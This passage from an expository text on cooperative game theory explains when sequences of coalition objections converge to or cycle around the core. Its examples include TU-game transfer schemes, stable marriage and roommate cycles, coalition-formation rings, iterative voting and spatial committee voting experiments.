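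Cesco's scheme of 1998 also keeps the total fixed. In its basic step, as defined in *U-transfer schemes and dynamical systems in n-person TU-games* (Cesco and Calí, 2004), a coalition takes its whole excess from the outsiders in equal amounts and divides it equally among its members. In the "maximal" version, the coalition with the largest excess always goes next. The equal-split sequence from (2, 5, 5) that approaches (4, 4, 4) is an example.

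Each transfer goes in the same direction as that coalition's pull in the cohesion flow, but only one coalition acts at a time, and it takes its full excess. By the same distance argument, taking any positive amount up to the excess moves the allocation closer to every core allocation. These transfers therefore cannot cycle in a game with a nonempty core, whichever short coalition goes next.

They can also arrive, unlike the flow. In the four-player game, two transfers are enough:

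(0.7, 0.3, 0, 1) → (0.35, 0.65, 0.35, 0.65) → (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

Players 2 and 3 make the first objection, and players 1 and 3 make the second. Both objections are strict. The cycle in that game is possible only because the objecting pairs divide the gains and losses unequally.

### Cycles of transfers when the core is empty

The distance argument does not apply when the core is empty, because there is no core point to measure from. Cesco proved in *Fundamental cycles of pre-imputations in non-balanced total utility games* (2003) that a game has an empty core if and only if some finite sequence of transfers returns to its starting point. In each transfer, a coalition takes no more than its excess and divides gains and losses equally. This result is an alternative to the Bondareva–Shapley theorem that uses cycles instead of inequalities.

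The two conditions are closely related. In a cycle, all the transfers add up to zero, and this forces the coalitions that made them to form a balanced collection. When three players divide a dollar by majority vote, for example, one cycle is

(1/3, 0, 2/3) → (2/3, 1/3, 0) → (0, 2/3, 1/3) → (1/3, 0, 2/3).

The three pairs move in turn, and each takes 2/3 of a dollar from the player it leaves out. Cesco and Calí show that in this game every imputation leads either to this cycle or to its mirror image if the pair with the largest excess always moves. From (0.4, 0, 0.6), three transfers lead to (0.325, 0, 0.675), which is one-eighth as far from (1/3, 0, 2/3) as the starting point.

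The scheme is sensitive to ties. At (0.5, 0, 0.5), the pairs {1, 2} and {2, 3} have the same excess, so a tiny change in the starting point can determine which pair moves first and which of the two cycles follows.

Cesco (2008), in *A general characterization for non-balanced games in terms of U-cycles*, strengthened the theorem by showing that there is always a cycle in which every coalition takes its whole excess. When Cesco (2015) returned to the subject in *Approximated Cycles in TU-Games*, it was still not known whether one can also require the coalition with the largest excess to move each time. Computer runs on games with an empty core had always ended in such a cycle, up to rounding error, but no one had proved that they must.

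The 2015 paper proves a weaker result about sequences in which the coalition with the largest excess always moves. These sequences stay bounded, so if the core is empty, they must return arbitrarily close to an allocation they have already visited. Conversely, if a sequence returns close enough to an earlier allocation, relative to the excesses along the way, the core must be empty. In practice, a computer can therefore prove that a core is empty without finding an exact cycle.

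Grotte proves that the continuous process converges even if the core is empty, to an allocation that minimizes total dissatisfaction. The coalitions that are still short there form a balanced collection, and their pulls cancel. In the dollar game, every path leads straight to equal shares, where each pair is short by 1/3 and D is 1/6. The allocation stays there because all three pairs pull on it at once, whereas it cycles when they take turns. Laplace Mermoud leaves games with an empty core to future work, but Grotte's theorem covers them.

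### Nobody chooses the path

The flow reaches the core by a route that no coalition would propose. At (2, 5, 5), player 2 belongs to a pair that is pulling for more money, but loses money from the start. Only player 1 gains, and player 1 cannot object without a partner. Players 2 and 3 could refuse to pay, and player 1 would have no way within the game to force them.

Breaking the motion into small objections partly answers this. Players 1 and 2 could move from (2, 5, 5) to (2.01, 5.01, 4.98), and players 1 and 3 could then move to (2.02, 4.99, 4.99). Both steps are strict objections, and together they follow the flow. In general, the path stays close to the flow if short coalitions make very small equal-split objections, take equally from all outsiders, and get turns in proportion to their excesses.

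But the players have little reason to object in this way. Players 1 and 2 settle for 0.02 when they could take a whole unit, and player 2 gains 0.01 and then loses twice as much to the next pair. Domination permits both these modest proposals and the large, lopsided ones that produce cycles.

The equal charge on outsiders can also fall on a player with no part in the dispute. Take the game in which each pair of players 1, 2 and 3 is worth 2 and all three together are worth 3, and add a null player 4, who adds nothing to any coalition. At (0, 1.5, 1.5, 0), the pairs {1, 2} and {1, 3} are each short by 0.5, as are the trios {1, 2, 4} and {1, 3, 4}. Player 4 is charged a total of 0.5 per unit of time by the two pairs and receives only 0.25 from the two trios, so player 4 loses money at first and gets it back only as the flow approaches the core.

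Grotte avoids this by weighting each coalition in inverse proportion to the number of coalitions of its size. A coalition collects money from outsiders at a rate equal to its excess times its weight. A null player who starts with nothing then stays at zero. Up to a common factor, these are the only weights that keep such a null player at zero and also treat players with the same opportunities alike. Any positive weights lead to the core if there is one, so the choice affects who pays along the way and where in the core the path ends.

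Grotte also asks why a coalition receiving less than its worth should keep bargaining when it could leave and take that worth at once. One answer is that its members belong to other coalitions and may expect to gain through those. This answer is less convincing for a player whose payoff has fallen to what they can get alone and is still falling. Grotte suggests that such a player might leave, after which the others would continue with a smaller game.

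Another of Grotte's models is easier to believe because it uses a referee, so the players do not have to agree on a direction. Players cannot pay one another, and coalitions make their demands to the referee. The referee gives credit to coalitions that hold less than their worth and, when the payments exceed v(N), charges everyone equally, which the players must accept. If play starts outside the core, the players' total holdings exceed v(N) at every later moment and fall to v(N) only in the limit, which is again a core allocation.

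No one has to consent to the process when it is used as a method of calculation. Laplace Mermoud suggests following the flow in small steps to find a core allocation, or to test whether one exists. Because D is a convex function, the descent cannot get stuck at an allocation where D is above its minimum, and if that minimum is above zero, the core is empty. However, each step requires the excess of every coalition, and 20 players form more than a million coalitions. Close cases are also hard to settle numerically. If three players divide 1 and each pair is worth 0.67, the core is empty, but the minimum of D is only about 0.000017.

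## Marriage markets and other games without transfers

The guarantee that some sequence of weak objections reaches the core depends on money, because one member of a coalition must be able to take a gain while the others keep what they have. People who marry or share a room often cannot divide gains this way, because each gets whatever the other's company is worth to them and cannot pass part of it on.

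A marriage market consists of men and women, each of whom ranks the members of the other group and the option of staying single. A matching divides them into couples and single people. A man and a woman who are not a couple form a blocking pair if each prefers the other to their current situation. A matching is stable if it has no blocking pair and nobody would rather be single than stay with their partner. Gale and Shapley proved in 1962 that every marriage market has a stable matching. Biró and Norman point out in *Analysis of Stochastic Matching Markets* that the stable matchings are the core of the corresponding game.

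An objection here means that a blocking pair marries. Any partners they leave become single.

### A cycle of eight matchings

Knuth showed in 1976 that these objections can cycle even though a stable matching always exists. Schipper and Zhang (2025), in *Matching, Unanticipated Experiences, Divorce, Flirting, Rematching, Etc*, reproduce his example, which has three men (1, 2 and 3) and three women (A, B and C). All six would rather have any partner than none.

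| Person | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 | B, A, C |
| 2 | A, C, B |
| 3 | A, B, C |
| A | 1, 3, 2 |
| B | 3, 1, 2 |
| C | 1, 3, 2 |

If 1A stands for the couple of man 1 and woman A, the stable matchings are {1A, 2C, 3B} and {1B, 2C, 3A}. The following objections never reach either matching.

| Current couples | New couple | Newly single |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, 2B, 3C | 1B | 2 and A |
| 1B, 3C | 2A | nobody |
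| 1B, 2A, 3C | 3B | 1 and C |
| 2A, 3B | 1C | nobody |
| 1C, 2A, 3B | 3A | 2 and B |
| 1C, 3A | 2B | nobody |
| 1C, 2B, 3A | 1A | 3 and C |
| 1A, 2B | 3C | nobody |

The last objection restores the first matching. Man 2 and woman C are a couple in both stable matchings but never in the cycle. They could have married at the last step, since man 2 prefers C to B and C is single. Man 3 and woman B would then have married too, completing a stable matching.

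The cycle continues only if people pass over better partners. At the start, for example, woman B marries man 1 although man 3, her favourite, would also marry her. Schipper and Zhang call a blocking pair mutually optimal if each is the best partner the other could get by blocking. Every matching in Knuth's cycle has such a pair, and marrying that pair at any point leads out of the cycle.

But Schipper and Zhang also found a market with four men and four women that cycles when the mutually optimal pair marries every time. Each of the eight matchings in the cycle has three couples, one single man and one single woman. The single man takes a woman from her partner, then the single woman takes a man from his partner, and these moves alternate. The two single people never marry each other, because one of them can always do better.

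### An order that always works

Roth and Vande Vate (1990), in *Random Paths to Stability in Two-Sided Matching*, proved that every matching can be turned into a stable one through some sequence of blocking pairs. In the version that Biró and Norman describe, people enter a group S one or two at a time. Nobody in S has a partner outside it, and each round ends with no blocking pair inside S.

1. Take a couple from the starting matching. If they can join S without creating a blocking pair, they enter together.
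2. Otherwise, one of them forms a blocking pair with someone in S. Suppose it is the man. He enters without his partner and marries the woman he likes best among those in S who would have him.
3. If she had a partner, that man is now single and looks for a new partner in S in the same way. This continues until nobody in S has lost a partner or the man who is looking finds no woman who would have him.
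4. The woman who stayed outside enters next, with the roles of men and women reversed. Anyone who was single at the start enters on their own.

While men are looking, a woman in S changes partners only for a man she prefers, so no couple can form twice in the same round, and the round must end. In the cycle with four men and four women, single men and single women take turns looking, and each group keeps undoing the other's gains.

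In Knuth's market, the procedure starts by admitting couple 1A. Couple 2B cannot enter together, because man 1 and woman B prefer each other, so B enters and marries man 1. Man 2 then enters and marries A. When man 3 enters, A leaves man 2 for him, and man 2 stays single until C enters and marries him. The couples form in the order 1B, 2A, 3A, 2C, which leads to the stable matching 1B, 2C, 3A. The first two steps are the same as in the cycle. At the third step, both A and B would accept man 3. He marries B, his second choice, in the cycle, but A in the procedure.

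The number of steps is at most the number of possible couples times the number of people, or 54 in this market. With n men and n women, this bound grows as n³. Garg and Hu (2020), in *Improved Paths to Stability for the Stable Marriage Problem*, give an algorithm whose path lengths grow only as n².

If every blocking pair always has a fixed positive chance of being chosen, choosing blocking pairs at random leads to a stable matching with probability one, because there are finitely many matchings. In Knuth's market, the only blocking pairs at the start are 1B and 3B. If 3B forms, the only remaining blocking pair is 2C, which completes a stable matching. If 1B and 3B are equally likely to be chosen first, the process has an even chance of reaching a stable matching in two steps. Schipper and Zhang add that a random process must sometimes choose a pair that is not mutually optimal, or it could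 get stuck in their cycle. They conclude that some friction in a market can help it reach a stable matching.

The result depends on abandoned partners becoming single. Knuth had asked about a process in which they immediately marry each other, so everyone always has a partner. Under this rule, his cycle takes four steps instead of eight. Tamura, and independently Tan and Su, showed that some matchings then cannot lead to any stable one. Tamura's market has five stable matchings and a set of sixteen unstable ones that lead only to one another.

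### How long stability takes

*Fragile Stable Matchings* (Rudov, 2024) shows that random blocking can take exponentially long to reach a stable matching. Rudov starts with any market that has a single stable matching and adds a small number of people. The new market still has only one stable matching, but at most matchings along the way, far more blocking pairs lead away from stability than towards it.

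Markets settle much faster when all firms rank workers in the same order and all workers rank firms in the same order. The best firm and the best worker stay together once they have met. The second-best pair can then do the same, and so on down the ranking. In Biró and Norman's experiments, randomly generated markets also settled much faster than markets designed to be slow.

People may also choose partners less haphazardly than the random process does. In *An Experimental Study of Decentralized Matching* (2024), laboratory markets with five stable matchings returned to an earlier matching 1.8 times on average, compared with 17.1 times in simulations with random blocking pairs.

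### Roommates

In the roommate problem, any two people can form a pair, and there may be no stable matching. Suppose person 1 most wants to live with 2, person 2 with 3, and person 3 with 1, and all three would rather have any roommate than none. If 1 and 2 live together, 2 leaves for 3. Then 3 leaves for 1, and 1 leaves for 2. Each of these matchings has exactly one blocking pair, so choosing blocking pairs at random cannot break the cycle.

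Tan proved in 1991 that no stable matching exists exactly when a suitable generalization of a stable matching contains an odd cycle of this kind. *The random stable roommates problem typically has no solution* (2026) concerns how common such cycles are when preferences are random.

If a stable matching exists and nobody is indifferent between two options, some sequence of blocking pairs always reaches one. Diamantoudi, Miyagawa and Xue (2002) prove this in *Random Paths to Stability in the Roommate Problem* by choosing a stable matching as a target. From any unstable matching, a sequence of at most three objections increases the number of pairs shared with the target. Repeating this either reaches the target or stops earlier at another stable matching.

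Indifference can block every path to a stable matching. In an example by Chung, person 2 would most like to live with person 1, and persons 2, 3 and 4 have a cycle of preferences among themselves. The only stable matching pairs 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, but person 1 is indifferent between living with 2 and living alone. If person 1 starts out alone, they gain nothing by joining person 2, and the other three keep changing partners forever. Allowing weak objections would solve this, because 1 and 2 could then pair up, with person 2 gaining and person 1 losing nothing.

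### Rings of coalitions

When larger groups can form, objections may be unable to reach a stable outcome even if nobody is indifferent. Diamantoudi and colleagues give an example by Bogomolnaia and Jackson in which three players rank the coalitions they could belong to:

| Player | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 | {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3}, {1, 3}, alone |
| 2 | {2, 3}, {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2}, alone |
| 3 | {1, 3}, {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3}, alone |

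The grand coalition is the only stable outcome, but successive objections that start from a pair never reach it. If players 1 and 2 form a pair, player 1 has no reason to admit player 3, and the only possible objection is for player 2 to leave with player 3. Player 3 then leaves with player 1, and player 1 leaves with player 2, which restores the first pair. As in Serrano and Volij's house market, one player always has their first choice and refuses to join a coalition of all three.

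In *Non-convergence to stability in coalition formation games*, Bonifacio, Inarra and Neme (2020) prove that a game's objections can cycle if and only if the players' preferences contain a ring. A ring is a circular list of at least three coalitions in which neighbouring coalitions share members, and every shared member prefers the next coalition to the current one. Here the ring is {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {1, 3}.

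A ring does not always prevent the players from reaching a stable outcome. Knuth's market has the ring 1B, 3B, 3A, 1A, but 1B and 3A have no members in common, so both couples can exist at once. Together with 2C, they form a stable matching. 3B and 1A also form a stable matching with 2C. The players can also leave a ring when a coalition from outside it recruits one of them.

Rings can overlap in a way that lets objections circulate among their coalitions without any other coalition breaking the cycle. Bonifacio and colleagues call this structure an effective ring component. They prove that a game with a stable outcome has starting points from which no path reaches stability if and only if it has such a component.

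One of their examples has six players, and its only stable outcome is {1, 2, 3}, {4}, {5, 6}. Players 5 and 6 like each other best and stay together once they have formed a pair. The others can then follow either of two rings:

- {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {1, 3}
- {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4}, {1, 3}

The rings share the pairs {1, 2} and {1, 3}, and differ only in whether player 4 joins players 2 and 3. From {1, 2}, objections can follow either ring, but both lead to {1, 3} and then back to {1, 2}. The four outcomes form an absorbing set, which objections never leave. A roommate problem has either stable matchings or larger absorbing sets, never both, but games with larger coalitions can have both.

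### A sharing rule can create the ring

Even when players rank coalitions by how much money they would receive, they cannot use transfers to win one another over if a fixed rule divides that money. Bonifacio and colleagues compare two such rules in a market with two firms, f and g, and two workers, 1 and 2. Under the Nash rule, a coalition divides its output to maximize the product of its members' utilities. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, each member gets the same fraction of the utility they would have from the whole output. The payoffs below are in the same order as the members in the table.

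| Coalition | Output | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| f, 1 | 20 | 12, 8 | 11.4, 8.6 |
| f, 2 | 37 | 12.3, 24.7 | 14.1, 22.9 |
| f, 1, 2 | 43 | 11.7, 7.8, 23.5 | 12.7, 6.9, 23.4 |
| g, 1, 2 | 83 | 49.8, 8.3, 24.9 | 49.6, 3.8, 29.6 |

Firm g and a single worker produce only 1. Under the Nash rule, both workers do best at firm g, and that outcome is stable. More generally, under this rule, two players who both belong to the same two coalitions always rank those coalitions the same way. This rules out rings, so some path always leads to a stable outcome.

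Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the only stable outcome is for firm f to hire both workers. But if f employs only worker 1, it prefers worker 2 and switches. Worker 2 then leaves with worker 1 for firm g, where worker 1 earns only 3.8 and so returns to f. These three coalitions form a ring from which no objection leads to the stable outcome.

With free transfers, firm g could keep 26 and pay the workers 20 and 37. Each worker would then earn as much as that worker and firm f could produce together, and no coalition could object. The sharing rule does not allow g to make this offer.

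### Transfers at different exchange rates

Hyperplane games are closer to ordinary coalitional games. The members of a coalition can still shift payoffs among themselves, but the rate at which one member's loss becomes another's gain may depend on the coalition. *On Scarf's theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games* (2025) explains that in an ordinary game, the payoffs a coalition can divide lie on the hyperplane where they add up to its worth. In a hyperplane game, each payoff is multiplied by a positive weight before they are added, and the weights can differ between coalitions.

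This change is enough to destroy the guaranteed path to a nonempty core, as Bhattacharya and Ziad proved in *The Core as the Set of Eventually Stable Outcomes*. A variation on the game whose only core allocation is (1, 1, 1) illustrates how this can happen. All three players still divide 3, players 2 and 3 can still divide 2, and a single player can still get nothing alone. But players 1 and 2 can now obtain any payoffs with

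2x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ 5,

and players 1 and 3 can obtain any payoffs with 2x₁ + 3x₃ ≤ 5. In either pair, player 1 gains 3 for every 2 that the partner gives up.

The core is still just (1, 1, 1). Players 2 and 3 must together get at least 2, so player 1 gets at most 1. For the other two pairs, 2x₁ + 3x₂ and 2x₁ + 3x₃ must each be at least 5. Adding these two conditions gives 4x₁ + 3(x₂ + x₃) ≥ 10. Since x₂ + x₃ = 3 − x₁, player 1 must get at least 1, and therefore exactly 1. The same two conditions then give players 2 and 3 at least 1 each.

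Suppose players 2 and 3 both have more than 1, as at (0, 1.5, 1.5). They cannot object together, so any objection must come from player 1 and one of them, say player 2. Player 2 still has more than 1 after the objection, because no member of an objecting coalition may lose. Under the pair's limit, player 1 must then have so much less than 1 that the two have less than 2 between them, which leaves player 3 with more than 1. The same argument applies if player 1 objects with player 3. Players 2 and 3 therefore both have more than 1 after every objection, and the process never reaches the core.

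If player 1 takes the whole gain each time, the allocations can still approach it:

(0, 1.5, 1.5) → (0.25, 1.5, 1.25) → (0.625, 1.125, 1.25) → (0.8125, 1.125, 1.0625) → …

With one-for-one transfers, player 1 and a partner could leave the third player with exactly 1, and the next objection could then reach (1, 1, 1). In the new game, this sequence is impossible even with weak objections.

### Evicting people from houses

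Changing the definition of what owners may do can create a path where none existed. Klaus, Chen and Triêu (2026), in *Serial Top Trading Cycles and the Exclusion Core in Mixed-Ownership Object Allocation*, treat ownership as a right to exclude others. A coalition can evict whoever occupies an object it owns, then use the evicted person's ownership rights to evict others, and so on. A coalition can object if all its members gain and it can evict every outsider who loses. The exclusion core consists of the allocations to which no coalition can object.

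These objections can cycle in a market like Serrano and Volij's, where three people each own a house and like their own least. Person 1 most wants person 2's house, person 2 wants person 3's, and person 3 wants person 1's. Suppose persons 1 and 2 have swapped. The cycle then proceeds as follows:

1. Persons 2 and 3 take each other's houses and evict person 1, who returns home.
2. Persons 1 and 3 take each other's houses and evict person 2, who returns home.
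3. Persons 1 and 2 take each other's houses and evict person 3, who returns home.

Each return home is a separate objection, so the full cycle has six steps. Every objection comes from the smallest coalition that could make one at that point.

Persons 2 and 3 could have ended the process immediately. Person 2 could have taken person 3's house, and person 3 could have taken person 1's original house, which person 2 was leaving. Person 1 would have kept their favourite house, so nobody would have lost or needed to be evicted. In Serrano and Volij's process, the same move would have needed person 1's consent.

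Klaus and colleagues prove that a path to the exclusion core always exists if each object belongs either to one person or to everyone. Their algorithm starts from the current allocation. Each person points to their favourite object, and each privately owned object points to its owner. Each public object points to the person who has it or, if nobody has it, to the remaining person highest on a priority list. Following these arrows leads to a cycle, whose members take the objects they point to and leave. The algorithm then repeats with everyone else. The players can reach the exclusion core through valid objections by carrying out these trades one at a time and evicting occupants where necessary. Random objections therefore also reach it with probability one, as long as each available objection has a positive probability that depends only on the current allocation.

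The guarantee can fail if some objects belong to several people but not to everyone. In one example with five people and three objects, two of which are co-owned, four allocations outside the exclusion core form a cycle that no objection leads out of.

### Voters who change their votes together

Similar problems arise when voters form coalitions. Goldberg, Mavronicolas and Wąs (2026), in *Complexity of (Non-)Convergence in Iterative Voting*, study elections in which the candidate with the most votes wins. A group of voters may switch to another candidate if this makes that candidate win and every member prefers the new winner to the old one. A state in which no group can do this is a strong equilibrium.

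In one of their examples, voters 1 and 2 rank the candidates a, b, c. Voter 3 ranks them b, a, c, voter 4 ranks them c, a, b, and voter 5 ranks them c, b, a. Candidate c wins all ties, and b wins ties with a. If everyone starts by voting for their favourite, the following cycle is possible.

| Votes of voters 1 to 5 | Winner | Next change |
|---|---|---|
| a, a, b, c, c | c | 3 switches to a |
| a, a, a, c, c | a | 3 and 5 switch to b |
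| a, a, b, c, b | b | 4 switches to a |
| a, a, b, a, b | a | 4 and 5 switch to c |

Voters 1 to 4 all voting for a is a strong equilibrium, but no sequence of changes from the sincere votes reaches it. Voter 3 will switch to a only while c is winning, and voter 4 only while b is winning. Candidate c cannot win without voter 4, so voter 3 would have to make the final switch to a before voter 4 does. Voter 4 could then switch only if b took the lead without voter 3's vote.

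If c was winning just before, b would need the votes of voters 1, 2 and 3 to overtake it. If a was winning, voters 1, 2 and 3 must all have been voting for a. Only voter 5 could then switch to b, and one vote would not be enough.

Checking whether a given state is a strong equilibrium is easy. For each rival candidate, one gives that candidate the vote of everyone who prefers them to the current winner, then recounts. It is much harder to decide whether sincere votes can lead to a strong equilibrium within a given number of steps. Goldberg and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

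The proof translates a known hard problem into an election. The problem is to decide whether some of the sets in a given list of three-element sets cover every element exactly once. In the election, each set is a candidate and each element is a voter. A voter will switch to the eventual winner only while a set containing that voter's element is in the lead. The step limit lets only a third as many sets take the lead as there are elements, so the election can settle in time only if those sets cover every element without overlapping.

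Deciding whether the votes can cycle in a given number of steps is also NP-complete when voters have different weights and some votes are fixed. The proof uses the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. The numbers become the weights of voters who all start by supporting c but prefer b. If voters with exactly half the total weight switch to b, then b wins by a tie-break, and another voter of weight 1 can then change the winner to a. Everyone prefers c to a, so they all return to c. If more than half the weight switches to b, the voter of weight 1 cannot change the result and the process stops. A cycle therefore exists exactly when the numbers can be split equally.

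## Committee votes on two-dimensional policies

The voters in the last example chose among three candidates, but a committee that sets two budgets at once can choose any point in a plane. Such a committee rarely has a core. In the standard model, called spatial voting, each member has an ideal point and prefers policies closer to it. One policy beats another if it is closer to the ideal points of a majority of members. Members cannot pay one another, only majorities can object, and the core consists of the policies that no other policy beats.

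When a committee with an odd number of members votes on a single budget, there is always a core. Duncan Black showed that the median member's ideal amount beats every other amount, because the median member and everyone who wants less vote against any increase, and the median member and everyone who wants more vote against any cut.

A second budget changes this. Suppose three members decide how much to change the budgets for roads and schools. Member 1 wants no change, (0, 0), member 2 wants to add 10 to roads, (10, 0), and member 3 wants to add 10 to schools, (0, 10). Every policy then loses to some other policy:

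- If the schools budget changes, members 1 and 2 both prefer to leave it alone and keep the same roads budget.
- If only the roads budget changes, members 1 and 3 both prefer (0, 0).
- At (0, 0), members 2 and 3 both prefer (5, 5).

In each case, two members move the policy straight towards the line through their ideal points, which brings it closer to both. A policy is safe from all three pairs only if it lies on all three lines. The lines form a triangle, so no such policy exists, and three votes are enough for a cycle.

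| Current policy | Distance from members 1, 2 and 3 | Members who object | Next policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3.0, 7.0, 10.4 | 2 and 3 | (6, 4) |
| (6, 4) | 7.2, 5.7, 8.5 | 1 and 3 | (0, 5) |
| (0, 5) | 5.0, 11.2, 5.0 | 1 and 2 | (3, 0) |

### Plott's condition

In 1967 Charles Plott worked out when a larger committee has a core. If the number of members is odd and no two share an ideal point, a policy c is in the core exactly when it is one member's ideal point and the other members can be paired so that c lies on the line segment between the two ideal points in each pair.

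Such a policy survives every vote. The member whose ideal point is c opposes any change. In each pair, the two members' ideal points lie in opposite directions from c, so a move that brings the policy closer to one takes it further from the other. At most half of the remaining members can gain, which is one vote short of a majority.

The condition is also necessary. If c were nobody's ideal point, some line through c would miss every ideal point. With an odd number of members, one side of the line would contain the ideal points of a majority, who would all gain from a small move toward their side. So c must be the ideal point of one of the n members.

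Take any line through c and another ideal point. Suppose k members are on the line in one direction from c and m in the other, with p and q members on the two sides of the line. Tilting the line slightly one way adds the k members to the side with p, and tilting it the other way adds them to the side with q. Neither enlarged side can be a majority, so p + k and q + k are both at most (n − 1)/2. Adding these gives p + q + 2k ≤ n − 1. Since n − 1 = p + q + k + m, k is at most m. By the same argument with the directions exchanged, m is at most k. So k = m, and the members on the line pair off in opposite directions from c.

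This makes the core fragile. It survives if a member becomes more extreme, with an ideal point that moves directly away from c. But if the ideal point moves sideways by any amount, the member no longer has an exact opposite and the core disappears.

### From any policy to any other

Without a core, an agenda-setter who controls the proposals can take the committee almost anywhere. In the three-member example, reflecting a policy across the line through two members' ideal points leaves its distance from each of those points unchanged. A proposal slightly short of the mirror image is closer to both points, so both members vote for it. The agenda-setter can therefore move a policy almost to its mirror image across any pair's line by making a small concession. Below, each concession is 0.1 in one or both budgets.

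| Vote | In favour | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | (2, 2) |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | (2, −1.9) |
| 2 | 1 and 3 | (−1.9, −1.9) |
| 3 | 2 and 3 | (11.8, 11.8) |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | (11.8, −11.7) |
| 5 | 1 and 3 | (−11.7, −11.7) |
| 6 | 2 and 3 | (21.6, 21.6) |

All three members like the last policy much less than the first. Without the concessions, these six flips would add exactly 20 to both budgets from any starting point, so the agenda-setter can repeat them to move the policy as far out as they like. Once it is far enough away, all three members prefer whatever policy the agenda-setter originally wanted, and they adopt it in one more vote.

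McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved in general that if members judge policies by distance and there is no core, a sequence of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other. In 1978, Norman Schofield extended the theorem to the wider class of preferences described by concave utility functions. The combined result is now called the McKelvey–Schofield chaos theorem.

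McKelvey (1979) then dropped the assumption about distance in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*. His new theorem requires only that members have continuous utility functions and that no two members' preferences coincide locally. Under these conditions, a majority path links almost any two policies. He concluded that an agenda can reach virtually any policy, including one that every member likes less than some alternative.

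The theorem establishes that a path exists. To use it, an agenda-setter has to know the members' preferences, control every proposal and have time for as many votes as the path requires. Members must also vote for the closer policy each time without considering where later votes will lead, as the two losers did when one player steered the votes over a dollar. The theorem does not imply that a committee whose members take turns making proposals will follow such a path.

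### How far one vote can move the policy

A median line is a line with at most half of the members' ideal points strictly on either side. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line. If the yolk has radius r, a single vote can move the policy at most 2r further from the yolk's centre, so moving it far from the centre takes many votes when r is small.

If y beats x, the majority who prefer y are all on y's side of the perpendicular bisector between x and y, so the median line parallel to the bisector is on that side too. The yolk, which has radius r, reaches that median line, so its centre can be at most r past the bisector on x's side. Since x and y are mirror images across the bisector, y can be at most 2r further from the centre than x is.

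In the three-member example, the yolk is the circle inscribed in the triangle. Its radius is 2.9, so each vote can move the policy up to 5.9 further out. The third and sixth votes in the table come close to this limit.

When an odd-sized committee satisfies Plott's condition, every median line passes through the core and the yolk is a single point. Each successful vote then brings the policy strictly closer to the core, so votes cannot cycle. The core also beats every other policy in a direct vote. The four-player game with two dollars had a stable core too, but it allowed cycles because a pair could choose which outsider to pay. A winning majority here has no such choice because it sets a single policy for everyone.

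### Fiorina and Plott's committees

Fiorina and Plott (1978), in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule*, tested these ideas with paid committees of five. Each committee had to choose a point on a grid on a blackboard, and each member earned more the closer the chosen point was to their ideal point. Voting began from a policy near the edge of the board. A member with a proposal raised a hand and, if the experimenter called on them, the committee voted between the proposal and the current policy. The winner became the current policy. Voting continued until a majority agreed to adjourn, and only the final policy affected the payments.

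In the version with a core, the ideal points were A (39, 68), B (30, 52), C (25, 72), D (62, 109) and E (165, 32). A lies between B and D and also between C and E, so it is the core. In one of the other versions, A moved 15 units to (51, 59), and the core disappeared.

Plott's condition must hold exactly, and these whole-number coordinates narrowly fail it. The line from B to D misses A's ideal point, (39, 68), by about 0.015 units, so strictly speaking this core is empty too. However, the only policies that beat A's ideal point are within about 0.03 units of it, and no other whole-number proposal is that close.

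When there was a core, the committees ended at or near it, and it predicted the results better than the other theories Fiorina and Plott compared. Moving A's ideal point eliminated the core, but the outcomes were only slightly more spread out and stayed close to where it had been. Whether members could talk to one another also had little effect, but lowering the payments changed the results considerably. Fiorina and Plott therefore doubted that one could learn much about politics from experiments with little or no payment.

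The rule for ending the process could affect individual results. An earlier experiment by Halfpenny and Taylor had ended as soon as a proposal defeated five alternatives. Fiorina and Plott calculated that this rule would have changed 17 of the 40 outcomes in the version with a core, assuming that no one voted differently under it. In those 17 committees, at least one policy defeated five or more alternatives but did not become the final decision.

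### Changing how the voting ends

In *Stopping rules for majority voting* (2018), Dougherty, Kisaalita and colleagues reran both versions with 49 groups of five at the University of Georgia. Members used computers and could not communicate, but they could see what any policy would pay each of them. A member at distance d from the final policy earned 1,000 × e^(−d/55) points, worth up to $18, on top of a $5 fee. Each round, the computer chose a proposer at random. In some groups a majority could end the voting, in others it ended after 15 minutes, and in the rest only E, whose ideal point is furthest from the core, could end it.

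| What ended the voting | Average distance from (39, 68), with a core | The same distance, without a core | Average rounds, with and without a core |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority vote | 7.7 | 16.1 | 7.8 and 11.1 |
| A 15-minute limit | 22.6 | 11.2 | 11.7 and 12.8 |
| E's decision | 52.7 | roughly twice the other groups' average | 32 and 29.3 |

Each average covers only eight or nine groups, so a single group can change it a lot. Excluding one group that never left the starting policy lowers the average of 22.6 to 4.4. Excluding a group without a core that adjourned at (100, 71) after a single vote lowers the average of 16.1 to about 9.7. Among groups that did not depend on E to stop, losing the core therefore made little difference, as in the original experiment.

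Giving E control over stopping made a much larger difference. A policy can then last only if no majority that includes E wants to leave it. In the version with a core, every point on the line segment from A to E is therefore stable. A move from the segment that brings the policy closer to E takes it further from A and C, so E would need both B and D for a majority. But the segment lies inside the triangle formed by B, D and E, so no move from it can bring the policy closer to all three.

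The eight groups of this kind ended an average of 8.4 units from the segment and about 80 units from E's ideal point, compared with more than 130 under the other two rules. When A's ideal point moved, the theory predicted an outcome exactly at E's ideal point, but these groups ended an average of 108 units from it.

Prolonging the voting did not seem to help E. When there was no core, the groups that voted for more rounds tended to end further from E's ideal point. An E who was doing badly had more reason to continue, so this does not prove that persistence hurt E. In one group, E's first proposal passed, but E chose to keep going. The others immediately moved the policy back towards A, and the group continued for 60 rounds.

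### The uncovered set

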